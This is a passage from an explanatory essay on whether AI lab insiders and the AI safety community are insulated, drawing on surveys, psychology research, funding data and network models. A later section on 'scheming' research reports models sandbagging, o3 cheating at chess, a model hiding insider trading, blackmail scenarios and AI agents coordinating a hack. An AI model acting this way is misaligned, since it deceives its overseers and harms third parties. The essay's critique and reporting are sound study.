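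The researchers also asked whether regulation should increase or decrease in six areas. Founders were more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas, where most founders had no business to protect. Both groups were more opposed to regulating drones, self-driving cars and internet data, but the gap between them was barely wider than in the first three areas. The researchers added this analysis in response to a reviewer's comment, so it was not in the plan they had registered in advance.

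Together, the tests make it unlikely that founders were only protecting the technology industry, but they don't rule out a broader self-interest. Founders also set prices and hire and fire workers, so rules that limit a florist's freedom to do these things could limit theirs too. In an interview for *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand, 2020), Broockman said he was sure that self-interest played some role. Knowledge could matter as well, since someone who has studied economics may consider higher holiday prices a sensible way to deal with a shortage.

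Critics responded to the survey by calling the founders "opportunistically liberal", happy to support any policy that does not hurt their companies. Ferenstein replied in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics* that dozens of founders had described to him a coherent political philosophy based on optimism about the future. Eighty percent of those surveyed preferred economic growth to policies that would ensure equality but slow growth. But a coherent philosophy can also suit the founders' own interests. The survey's tax questions were about people with high annual earnings, whereas a founder's wealth is mostly stock, which isn't subject to income tax until the founder sells it. Supporting those taxes may therefore have cost many founders less than it seemed to.

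### Computer science students

If founders acquire their views by working in the industry, students should not have them yet. In March 2018, Broockman and colleagues gave the same survey to undergraduates at Stanford, the university that produces the most founders of funded technology companies. Fifty-seven percent of computer science majors chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39 percent of biology majors. The computer science students also judged Uber and the florists much as the founders did.

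Biology majors make a good comparison group because they attend the same wealthy university in the middle of Silicon Valley. Among them, 39 percent chose this combination, close to the 36 percent of ordinary Democrats who did. Computer science majors were already 21 points above ordinary Democrats, and founders were 24 points above them. So on this question, almost all of the difference existed before the students had started careers, as expected if selection explains it.

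Unions were an exception. Computer science majors viewed them much as other Democrats did, while about three-quarters of founders wanted them weakened. People may therefore change their minds about unions after they enter the industry, perhaps because they manage staff, have a financial interest in lower labor costs, or spend years among other employers.

The comparison can't prove that selection is the cause, because the students and the founders are different people, and nobody followed the students to see which of them started companies or whether their views changed. Computer science majors may also influence each other through shared classes, internships and housing, so a form of insulation could begin in college. Or they may already be thinking about the companies they hope to own, though that would not explain why they defend florists.

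Applying the result to AI also requires some caution, because the survey had no questions about existential risk or jobs lost to AI, and most founders of technology companies in 2017 had never trained a large model. The survey shows that an industry can attract people with unusual views, but it doesn't show whether frontier labs do.

### Founders' politics since 2017

Only 8.8 percent of the founders surveyed supported Donald Trump in 2016. Malhotra told Gelfand in 2020 that technology donors would probably promote most traditional Democratic causes but move the party to the right on regulation. But two of the most prominent, Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, instead backed Trump in 2024, and the heads of several of the largest technology companies attended his inauguration in January 2025.

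Selection cannot explain why someone who has been in the industry for decades changes parties, but a person can change parties without changing values. A founder who voted Democratic in 2016 despite disliking regulation might have switched when the Biden administration took a tougher line on technology companies and proposed taxing the unrealized capital gains of the very rich. Financial interest would predict the same switch. The best-known investors are a poor guide to thousands of less famous founders, so their views don't show whether the 2017 figures still hold or have reversed.

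### Does wealth reduce empathy?

Some critics think insulation affects people's feelings as well as the information they get, so that people who don't need others stop caring about them. A well-known paper supports this idea. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) argued that money and independence make people more focused on themselves and more comfortable with greed. In two of its seven studies, observers at California intersections found that drivers of higher-status cars were more likely to cut off other vehicles and pedestrians. In another, people prompted to feel high in rank took an average of 1.17 candies from a jar meant for children, while people prompted to feel low in rank took 0.60.

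One of the studies resembles a situation that AI may make common. Participants imagined they were employers negotiating pay with a candidate who wanted a long-term job, but they knew the job would soon disappear. Participants of higher social class said they were less likely to tell the candidate the truth.

These studies were small. The one on pedestrians covered 152 cars, only 13 of them in the highest category. Most of the main results also barely passed the usual test of statistical significance, and such results are less likely to hold up when other researchers repeat the work.

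The negotiation result did not replicate. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, tested 35 hypotheses about social class on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India, and confirmed about half. In the negotiation task, higher-class participants were slightly more honest than others in three of the countries, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland. Only the American sample showed higher-class people feeling less compassion, and the difference was tiny.

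Broader reviews support the same conclusion. *Social class and prosociality* (2025) combines 471 studies of helping and generosity, with more than 2.3 million participants in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more generous and helpful, with a correlation of 0.065, so class accounted for about 0.4 percent of the variation. The correlation fell to 0.016 when people acted in private, so some of the extra generosity may be for show. An earlier paper, *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, also mostly found higher-class people more generous, using eight large representative studies.

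Other results in the four-country study give the critics more support. Higher-class people felt more entitled in every country except Switzerland, and in all four countries they were more biased against people with little education. A lab employee could give generously to charity and still assume that a warehouse worker has nothing useful to say about AI. But Batruch and colleagues found that higher-class Americans were less likely than other Americans to blame events such as a layoff on the person's own character. These studies compare ordinary differences in income, education and status, so they can't show how having $10 million in stock affects anyone.

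### Rich campuses and poorer classmates

There is better evidence that the people around us change our political opinions. In *College Socialization and the Economic Views of Affluent Americans*, Mendelberg, McCabe and Thal used surveys that 64,924 American students took when they entered college and again as seniors. Affluent students at colleges with many other affluent students became more conservative about economic policy, but not about social issues. Poorer students at the same colleges did not become more conservative about economic policy. The effect was greatest at colleges where many students wanted to make a lot of money. There, it was nearly as large as the 20-point gap in economic views between affluent and middle-income adults.

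The researchers surveyed the same students twice, so they could separate the views students arrived with from those they acquired later. They also matched similar students at different colleges, looked separately at students who had little choice of college, and found the effect in a natural experiment. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

Mendelberg and colleagues think students absorb a campus's norms more than the opinions of particular friends. The students most involved in campus social life changed the most. If AI labs work similarly, a researcher whose sister is a nurse could still adopt the office's view of the future because everyone at work seems to take it for granted. Norms don't always favor the rich, though. Technology founders also spend time with wealthy people, yet most founders supported higher taxes on high earners.

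In *The Impact of Diversity on Perceptions of Income Distribution*, Londoño-Vélez (2022) studied the opposite change at an elite university in Colombia, where a new financial aid program had increased the share of low-income students. The increase was larger in some majors and entering classes than in others, so Londoño-Vélez could compare rich students who had many new low-income classmates with those who had few. Rich students with more low-income classmates made a more varied group of friends, had a more accurate idea of how incomes are distributed, and supported redistribution more.

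This study is the strongest evidence for the mechanism that critics of the AI industry describe, because contact corrected a factual mistake as well as changing opinions. But the contact lasted for years, between students of the same age on the same courses, and few meetings between engineers and data workers would be like that. The study also does not show that contact changes how people rank technological risks.

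### The contact hypothesis

Psychologists have studied contact between groups since before the Second World War, mostly as a remedy for prejudice. In 1954, Gordon Allport proposed that contact reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, share goals, cooperate, and have the support of authorities or custom. In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies and concluded that contact generally reduces prejudice, even when these conditions are missing. The average reduction was 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate effect by the standards of psychology.

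However, 95 percent of those studies did not assign contact at random. People with little prejudice are more likely to seek out members of other groups, so contact and tolerance can be correlated even if contact changes nobody. The same problem makes it hard to separate selection from insulation in AI.

Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, found only 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. The average effect was large, but it almost vanished in the three experiments whose researchers had published an analysis plan in advance. None of the experiments tested the effect of interracial contact on people older than 25. Paluck and colleagues concluded that "the jury is still out" on contact as a policy.

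Many more experiments have appeared since then. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, combined 41 preregistered ones, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Contact alone improved attitudes and behavior by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of people who answer yes to a question from 50 to 54 percent. It improved people's relations with the individuals they met more than their views of the whole group. Face-to-face programs that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than others.

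This effect is small compared with the gap Pew found in concern about job loss, which was 25 percent among experts and 56 percent among the public. If concern follows a bell curve in both groups, the two averages are about 0.8 standard deviations apart, so an effect of 0.08 would close about a tenth of the gap. An engineer who met one call-center worker might help that person find another job without changing their own views on automation.

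But the comparison may understate the effect of contact. Half of the experiments involved an hour of contact or less, whereas any effect of insulation would build up over years. Only about 5 percent of the experiments concerned differences in socioeconomic status. The experiments also mostly measured prejudice, and an engineer can respect call-center workers while being wrong about what will happen to them. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect brief meetings to change much, but they don't show that a life spent among similar people has no effect.

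### Familiarity with safety arguments

People who worry about existential risk often say that skeptics haven't studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this on 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of those invited. Two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked in AI safety.

Many did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Fifty-eight percent were equally unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. One in three was unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI reliably pursue human values and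 interests.

Experts who knew these ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation.

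The direction of causation is also unclear. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample came mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge, England, that also funded the study, and they would have come across these terms in their work. In a field that small, knowing the vocabulary is partly a sign of belonging to the group. Knowledge, selection and insulation would all produce the same correlation.

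Field's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who is worried about alignment. Another was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that did not mention existential risk served as a baseline. Opinions barely changed, and the effects of the passages did not clearly differ. Only 87 people completed the second rating, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of whether a thorough education in the subject would change someone's mind.

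The survey also gives a hint about the role of financial interest. Experts rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a five-point scale. Industry employees averaged 3.57, compared with 3.27 for academics, who have less to gain from AI companies' success, and 1.57 for safety researchers. Specialty therefore seemed to matter much more than whether an expert worked for a company. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the survey included fewer than 20 people from industry and there is no information about what stock they owned.

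Safety researchers knew slightly less than other experts about some standard machine learning methods, so being more familiar with AI safety did not mean knowing more about every subject. Field also did not ask how well any of the experts understood the lives of people AI might affect, which is the knowledge critics say they lack.

### A study that could separate the four

A better study would start before anyone joined a lab. Researchers could ask final-year students about AI's risks and benefits, then follow them for several years, including those who went into other industries or did AI work far from any hub. The initial difference in views between future lab employees and their classmates would measure selection. Applicants whom a lab narrowly rejected would be an especially good comparison group, because they wanted the same job and had similar qualifications.

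Any later change among the people who joined could come from insulation, financial interest or knowledge, and each needs its own test:

- For insulation, researchers could record each year whom participants know in a range of occupations, and see whether those with fewer outside ties change more. They could also randomly assign some lab employees to work with call-center staff or data workers on a shared project for several months.
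- For financial interest, they could compare people who do the same job but own very different amounts of stock. Lab valuations have risen so quickly that engineers hired a year apart may differ by millions of dollars. Views should also change after employees sell, especially on questions such as liability for AI companies.
- For knowledge, they could give randomly chosen outsiders several weeks of training and access to the strongest models, and see whether their views move toward those of insiders. Everyone could also make forecasts with fixed dates, such as how many customer service jobs will exist in two years, so that researchers could check who was right.

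The part on selection would be fairly cheap. In the invented example, 60 percent of future lab employees and 30 percent of their classmates were optimists, and about 40 people from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. Finding the future employees would be harder. Only one in a hundred of the invented graduates joined a lab, so researchers would have to survey about 4,000 students to include 40 who later did.

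Testing the effect of contact would take many more people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about what Lowe found, researchers would need roughly 1,570 people with the extra contact and 1,570 without it. That is well over half of Anthropic's staff, so several labs would have to take part. The labs could make the whole study easier by inviting every job applicant to complete the first survey, if applicants could be sure that hiring managers would never see their answers.

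## How do shared funders and close ties shape AI safety research?

A close community can affect research without changing anyone's mind, because researchers need grants, jobs and readers. In AI safety, a fairly small group of people provides much of all three. If they share a blind spot, a researcher who notices the neglected problem may find nobody to fund work on it. This kind of insulation depends on how often researchers hear from scientists who disagree with them, and has little to do with whether they know any call-center workers.

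### Donors, nonprofits and labs

Much of the field's money comes from one technology fortune, that of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It funds nonprofits, universities, individual researchers and training programs. One of these programs, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. By the program's own count, cited in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), four in five former participants later work in the field, some for AI companies or the US government.

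Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is almost as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. This selectivity gives the people who run the program a lot of influence over who enters the field and which problems newcomers learn to consider important.

Staff also move among the organizations. The founder and several researchers of METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, came from frontier labs. It has also hired from Coefficient, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR grew out of. By late 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's reporter thought it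 would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab.

Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. It has little reason to exaggerate the problem, and its funding shows how hard it is to find an observer with no ties to the field.

None of this proves that anyone has been lenient toward a friend. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought that researchers handled these conflicts in good faith, and academics often marry each other too. But staff at some AI safety nonprofits have to judge companies where their friends work, whereas a historian married to a chemistry teacher doesn't have to judge whether the chemistry is safe.

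### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. These figures cover technical research, security and efforts to bring people into the field. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

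In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organization's chief executive, Berger (2026), reported that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including global health and farm animal welfare. AI safety therefore received about a third of the total, and in 2026 it may receive as much as all causes combined did in 2025.

Three recent grants come to almost $300 million. Coefficient approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress, is to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four.

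Decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient first spoke with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman about setting up an institute and approved $10 million for it 12 days later. Quick decisions suit a field that expects powerful AI within a few years, but they give skeptical colleagues fewer chances to object. The Tsimerman grant was meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, so a fast decision by an insider may also bring in new people.

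Coefficient has acknowledged the danger of its influence. In 2025 it wrote that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, made up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and that other donors could correct their blind spots. As an example, it said that technical safety research became more valuable as AI improved, but that it was slow to act on this while a smaller fund was already paying for such work.

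Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 other donors to AI safety, so some grants that appear to come from separate sources follow the same staff's recommendations. These donors can still widen the range of funded work a little by supporting projects that Coefficient's staff like but Good Ventures turns down, such as work by certain conservative groups.

### Money from Anthropic's staff

Much more money may soon come from inside a frontier lab. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the equity Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away was worth $112 billion at the IPO price. That is about 14 times what Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock with shares of its own.

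The money will take time to arrive because many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. AI safety will receive only part of it, as charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for donations. But even a tenth of the founders' pledge would be more than ten times what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

Anthropic has close ties to effective altruism, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela have distanced themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, cofounded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees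 say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

These gifts could create a conflict of interest. In February 2026 Anthropic updated its safety policy to recommend that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and to require that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, pointed out on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. Such a nonprofit might own no Anthropic stock but still need the stock price to stay high so that its donors could keep giving.

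AI safety nonprofits have different rules about taking money from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from labs. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, had not published any policy on gifts from lab employees.

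Critics expect the new donors to favor research that helps companies build AI safely over campaigns to stop them. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore has a stake in the matter, and a grantmaker could reject a protest group for other reasons. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, but a spokesperson said he and Tuna moved their holding to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. They may still think well of a company they chose to back.

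### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

In most sciences, researchers publish in journals, whose editors ask other specialists to check each paper before publishing it. Many AI safety researchers instead post their work on LessWrong, a forum for the rationalist community, or on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site that LessWrong's staff launched in 2018. Anyone can read both sites.

*How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a question-and-answer page from 2021, explains the Alignment Forum's rules for posting and membership. At the time, the forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Everyone else had to wait for a member or administrator to approve their work. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to become a member. People who wanted to join were advised to post a lot of good alignment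 research on LessWrong, and were likely to receive an offer only after several members were excited about it.

The administrators had a sensible reason for this, since members act as curators and a careless one could fill the site with poor work. But people tend to be excited by research that shares their assumptions, and a newcomer who thinks the members are asking the wrong questions has to impress those members to join. Journal editors can be just as partial, but a scientist rejected by one journal can usually try another.

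The AI researcher David Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in mainstream venues. They were busy and didn't want to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The last reason is the most worrying, because outsiders often spot mistakes that a whole group has made.

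Researchers at frontier labs also face internal review of what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering as part of a large review process. The employee said this discouraged people from starting projects they might not be able to publish. Another former researcher said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts concern one company, but they describe a commercial filter that would exist even if researchers had wider social circles.

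Mainstream peer review has problems too. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now post papers online before review, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT write their reviews. In *An Alignment Journal*, Riedel and MacKinlay propose, as a compromise, a journal that pays reviewers, works quickly, and publishes a reviewer's account of each accepted paper's contribution and caveats.

Their journal would give alignment research more scrutiny, but perhaps from many of the same people. One of its four initial advisers is Irving, who leads Resolution and previously worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Another works on alignment at Google DeepMind. Experts in a field this small are bound to have connections, and a journal that excluded them would have trouble judging the work. The best sign of independence would be how many of its reviewers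 came from outside the field.

### What 17 insiders said

People in the field have made many of these criticisms themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a project of the nonprofit FAR.AI, is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the movement's mistakes, eight said it was too insular. Two of them wanted more contact with universities, and two thought that computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for example, argued that many safety researchers treat human values as a fixed list, whereas social scientists see them as a product of how people interact. Others objected to jargon or to the dismissal of people who work on AI ethics.

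Four people thought that many in the field deferred too much to a few leading thinkers, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One suspected that this deference was often unconscious. Three complained that the community was too close to the big AI companies.

McLean did not raise every topic in every interview, so the other nine of the 17 interviewees did not necessarily disagree. The sample also wasn't random. McLean sought senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds, and nobody from MIRI was available. All the interviewees took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the sample did not include people who think the whole field rests on a mistake.

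The interviews also contain evidence against groupthink. McLean found more disagreement than expected, even about the field's most familiar fear, that a misaligned AI might take over. Seven people accepted this to some degree, two explicitly disagreed, and some were more concerned about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. The community is not entirely closed, since it publishes its members' complaints about insularity, but it could know about the problem for years without fixing it.

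### How a close network can settle too early

Sharing results usually helps scientists, but under some conditions it can lead all of them to give up on a good idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how in 2007 with a simple model:

1. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse.
2. Each uses whichever method they currently think is better.
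3. Those who try the new method share their results with their neighbors in a network.
4. Everyone updates their beliefs and chooses again.

If a run of bad luck wrongly convinces all the researchers that the new method is worse, they stop using it and never get the evidence that would correct them.

Suppose the old method works 50 percent of the time. The new one works either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and the truth is 60. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies a researcher's odds that the new method is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5:

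new odds = old odds × 1.5^(successes − failures)

In this invented example, six researchers sit in a circle. Those who are more than 50 percent confident in the new method try it ten times. The last two columns show each researcher's confidence afterward, first if all six share their results and then if each hears only from the two people beside them.

| Researcher | Confidence at the start | Successes in ten tries | Afterward, if all share | Afterward, in the ring |
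|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 60% | 5 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 65% | 5 | 27% | 65% |
| 4 | 55% | 5 | 19% | 55% |
| 5 | 40% | did not try | 12% | 40% |
| 6 | 30% | did not try | 8% | 8% |

When all six researchers share their results, they see 18 successes and 22 failures, which divides everyone's odds that the new method is better by about five. Everyone's confidence falls below 50 percent, and they abandon the better method for good. In the ring, researchers 3 and 4 never see researcher 1's unlucky results, so they keep using the new method. If each of them then has six successes in ten, researcher 5's confidence rises to 60 percent, and researcher 5 starts using the new method too.

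The four who try the new method would start this badly, with 18 or fewer successes in 40 tries, only about 4 percent of the time. But Zollman simulated many communities and found that fully connected ones agreed sooner and were wrong more often than less connected ones.

A later paper, *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016), showed that this result depends heavily on the numbers chosen for the model. Dense networks do worse mainly when the problem is hard, because the two methods are nearly equal, each researcher collects little data, or there are few researchers. If the four in the example above had each tried the new method 100 times, the chance that all six would give up after one round would be less than one in 10,000. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that reducing contact between scientists is "a robustly poor recommendation". Zollman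 (2025) also writes, in an overview of the research, that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members believe.

For much of its history, AI safety probably met the conditions for a hard problem, because it had few researchers and they could collect little evidence about how to control systems that nobody had built. The field now has many more people and powerful models to test, so the risk of settling on an answer too early should have fallen.

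However, the model leaves out funders, who decide which methods researchers can afford to try. If all four researchers who tried the new method had the same funder, and that funder lost confidence in it, all four might have to stop, even if two still believed in it. Funders should therefore keep paying a few people to work on unpopular ideas, while researchers continue to talk to each other.

Zollman's model is also an argument for insularity. When most academics dismissed the dangers of advanced AI, a small community that largely ignored those academics kept studying the subject. But the same separation can protect a bad idea, and the model gives no way to tell in advance whether a community's idea is good or bad.

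### The popularity of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine a neural network's internal workings to try to understand how it produces its answers. Critics say the network of funders and labs has made the field fashionable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers ignore mainstream publications and so reinvent existing methods. In 2024, two of these researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked that academics were joining in because there was free pizza, students needed advisers, and funders needed people to give grants to.

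In McLean's interviews, the approach received six votes as a promising way to reduce existential risk, more than any other kind of research, but also two votes against. Its supporters had reasons beyond its popularity. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that only looking inside a model could rule out that it was deceiving its developers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the approach in the "big if true" category. Research with a large enough potential payoff can deserve a lot of money even if most of its funders expect it to fail.

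One of the interviews also complicates Hendrycks's explanation, because at least one influential person at the field's largest funder was less enthusiastic about interpretability than many researchers were. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy at the time, wanted relatively more work on testing models' outward behavior, because such tests were already making progress and a breakthrough in interpretability might not come in time.

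In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. Late that year, the company effectively pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. A leading team could evidently still change its mind after disappointing results, which a network that settles too early fails to do. It is impossible to know whether the team would have changed its mind sooner in a less fashionable field. The duplicated work is easier to blame on insularity, because anyone who had read the earlier papers could have avoided it.

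### "Scheming" and ape language

The other dispute is about whether AI systems "scheme", meaning they secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, 12 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute compared research on this question to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They argued that studies of scheming were repeating many of the same mistakes.

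The ape studies had seemed very promising. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day act as an interpreter. But when he recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been giving Nim unconscious cues. In his longest "sentence", Nim begged for an orange with 16 signs in no particular order. After Terrace published these results, funders withdrew from the field.

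Summerfield and colleagues' main criticisms of the scheming research were that it relied on anecdotes, often had no proper control conditions, lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models in terms better suited to people. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to the worker to get past a test that blocks bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf.

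A study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, shows the problem with controls most clearly. Researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did, which could just show that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggested repeating such experiments with harmless stories. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better faces much the same conflict as a model told both to finish a task and to shut down. If models waver equally often in both cases, the shutdown result is not good evidence that a model wants to survive.

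They did accept some of the findings. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its chess games against a stronger program, and they thought it was fair to say that it often cheated. They also wrote that scheming might well be possible and that they wanted better research because the risk was serious.

Summerfield and colleagues' explanation for the weak methods is close to the claim of insulation. They wrote that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in "a tight-knit community" that expected very powerful AI soon, which created a risk of groupthink. This part of their argument has less evidence than the rest. They did not count how many authors or funders the papers shared, or check whether other machine learning papers had fewer of the same faults. That comparison matters because preprints and weak controls are common in machine learning.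 They also noted that researchers on AI's social harms can report results selectively.

Researchers who study scheming can reply that some of them had already stated the limits of their work. A study in which a model hid its insider trading described its single example as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often such behavior would occur. One example is enough to show that a model can deceive someone. A model that blackmails an employee only because the situation pushes it to is still dangerous, and contrived scenarios may be informative because companies do give AI agents goals, access to email and conflicting instructions.

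Later research has used more of the comparisons that the critics wanted. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, reported that a new kind of training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a large set of tests, though the model's growing ability to recognize tests may explain part of the drop. In a serious incident with a real target, OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that lasted several days. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate it independently. The hack alone doesn't show that the agents had secret goals, but it makes harmful behavior by AI agents much harder to dismiss as a product of researchers' stories.

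### Speed, trust and early work

The field's close ties also have advantages. Few universities wanted to study these risks when the work began. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Open Philanthropy started funding it in 2015 and concentrated on building institutions and training people. A donor who had waited for academics to agree would have started years later.

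Some of the early work has spread beyond the community. Redwood developed methods for limiting the damage an AI model could do even if it tried to get around its safeguards, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute now work on them too. Coefficient chose this example to attract other donors, so it is not a fair sample of Coefficient's grants. But it shows that people who work elsewhere can later adopt an idea from a small, closely connected group.

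Speed matters more in AI than in most sciences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is like three years in other fields. A warning about a model's dangerous behavior may be useless by then if the company has already replaced the model.

Trust also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. People who trust each other can share unfinished results, or discuss a way around a model's safeguards without publishing it for criminals to copy. But relying on trust disadvantages good applicants whom nobody in the field knows, and research suffers when friends check it less carefully than strangers would.

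Funders could reduce that second problem without delaying publication by paying scientists with no ties to the field to repeat the most influential experiments after they are published. One percent of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026 would be about $10 million, the same amount it granted Tsimerman in 12 days.

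## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Funders such as Coefficient Giving have helped research on catastrophic AI risks become a much larger field. Critics say this growth takes attention and money that could have helped people AI already harms. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the distraction argument.

### Three steps

Combined with the claim of insulation, the argument goes like this:

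1. Attention and money are limited, so more for one danger means less for others.
2. Well-off people rarely suffer AI's present harms, so they mostly fear remote catastrophes.
3. Well-off people have more influence over research and policy, so their fears crowd out other people's needs.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published a careful version of this argument in the journal Science in 2023. The Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* quotes their opening paragraph, in which they wrote that AI companies were "purportedly" investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current systems. They thought the field's technical agenda was inadequate for both current and future dangers. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with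 Alondra Nelson in Science* describes their alternative, "sociotechnical" safety, which studies an AI system together with the society that uses it.

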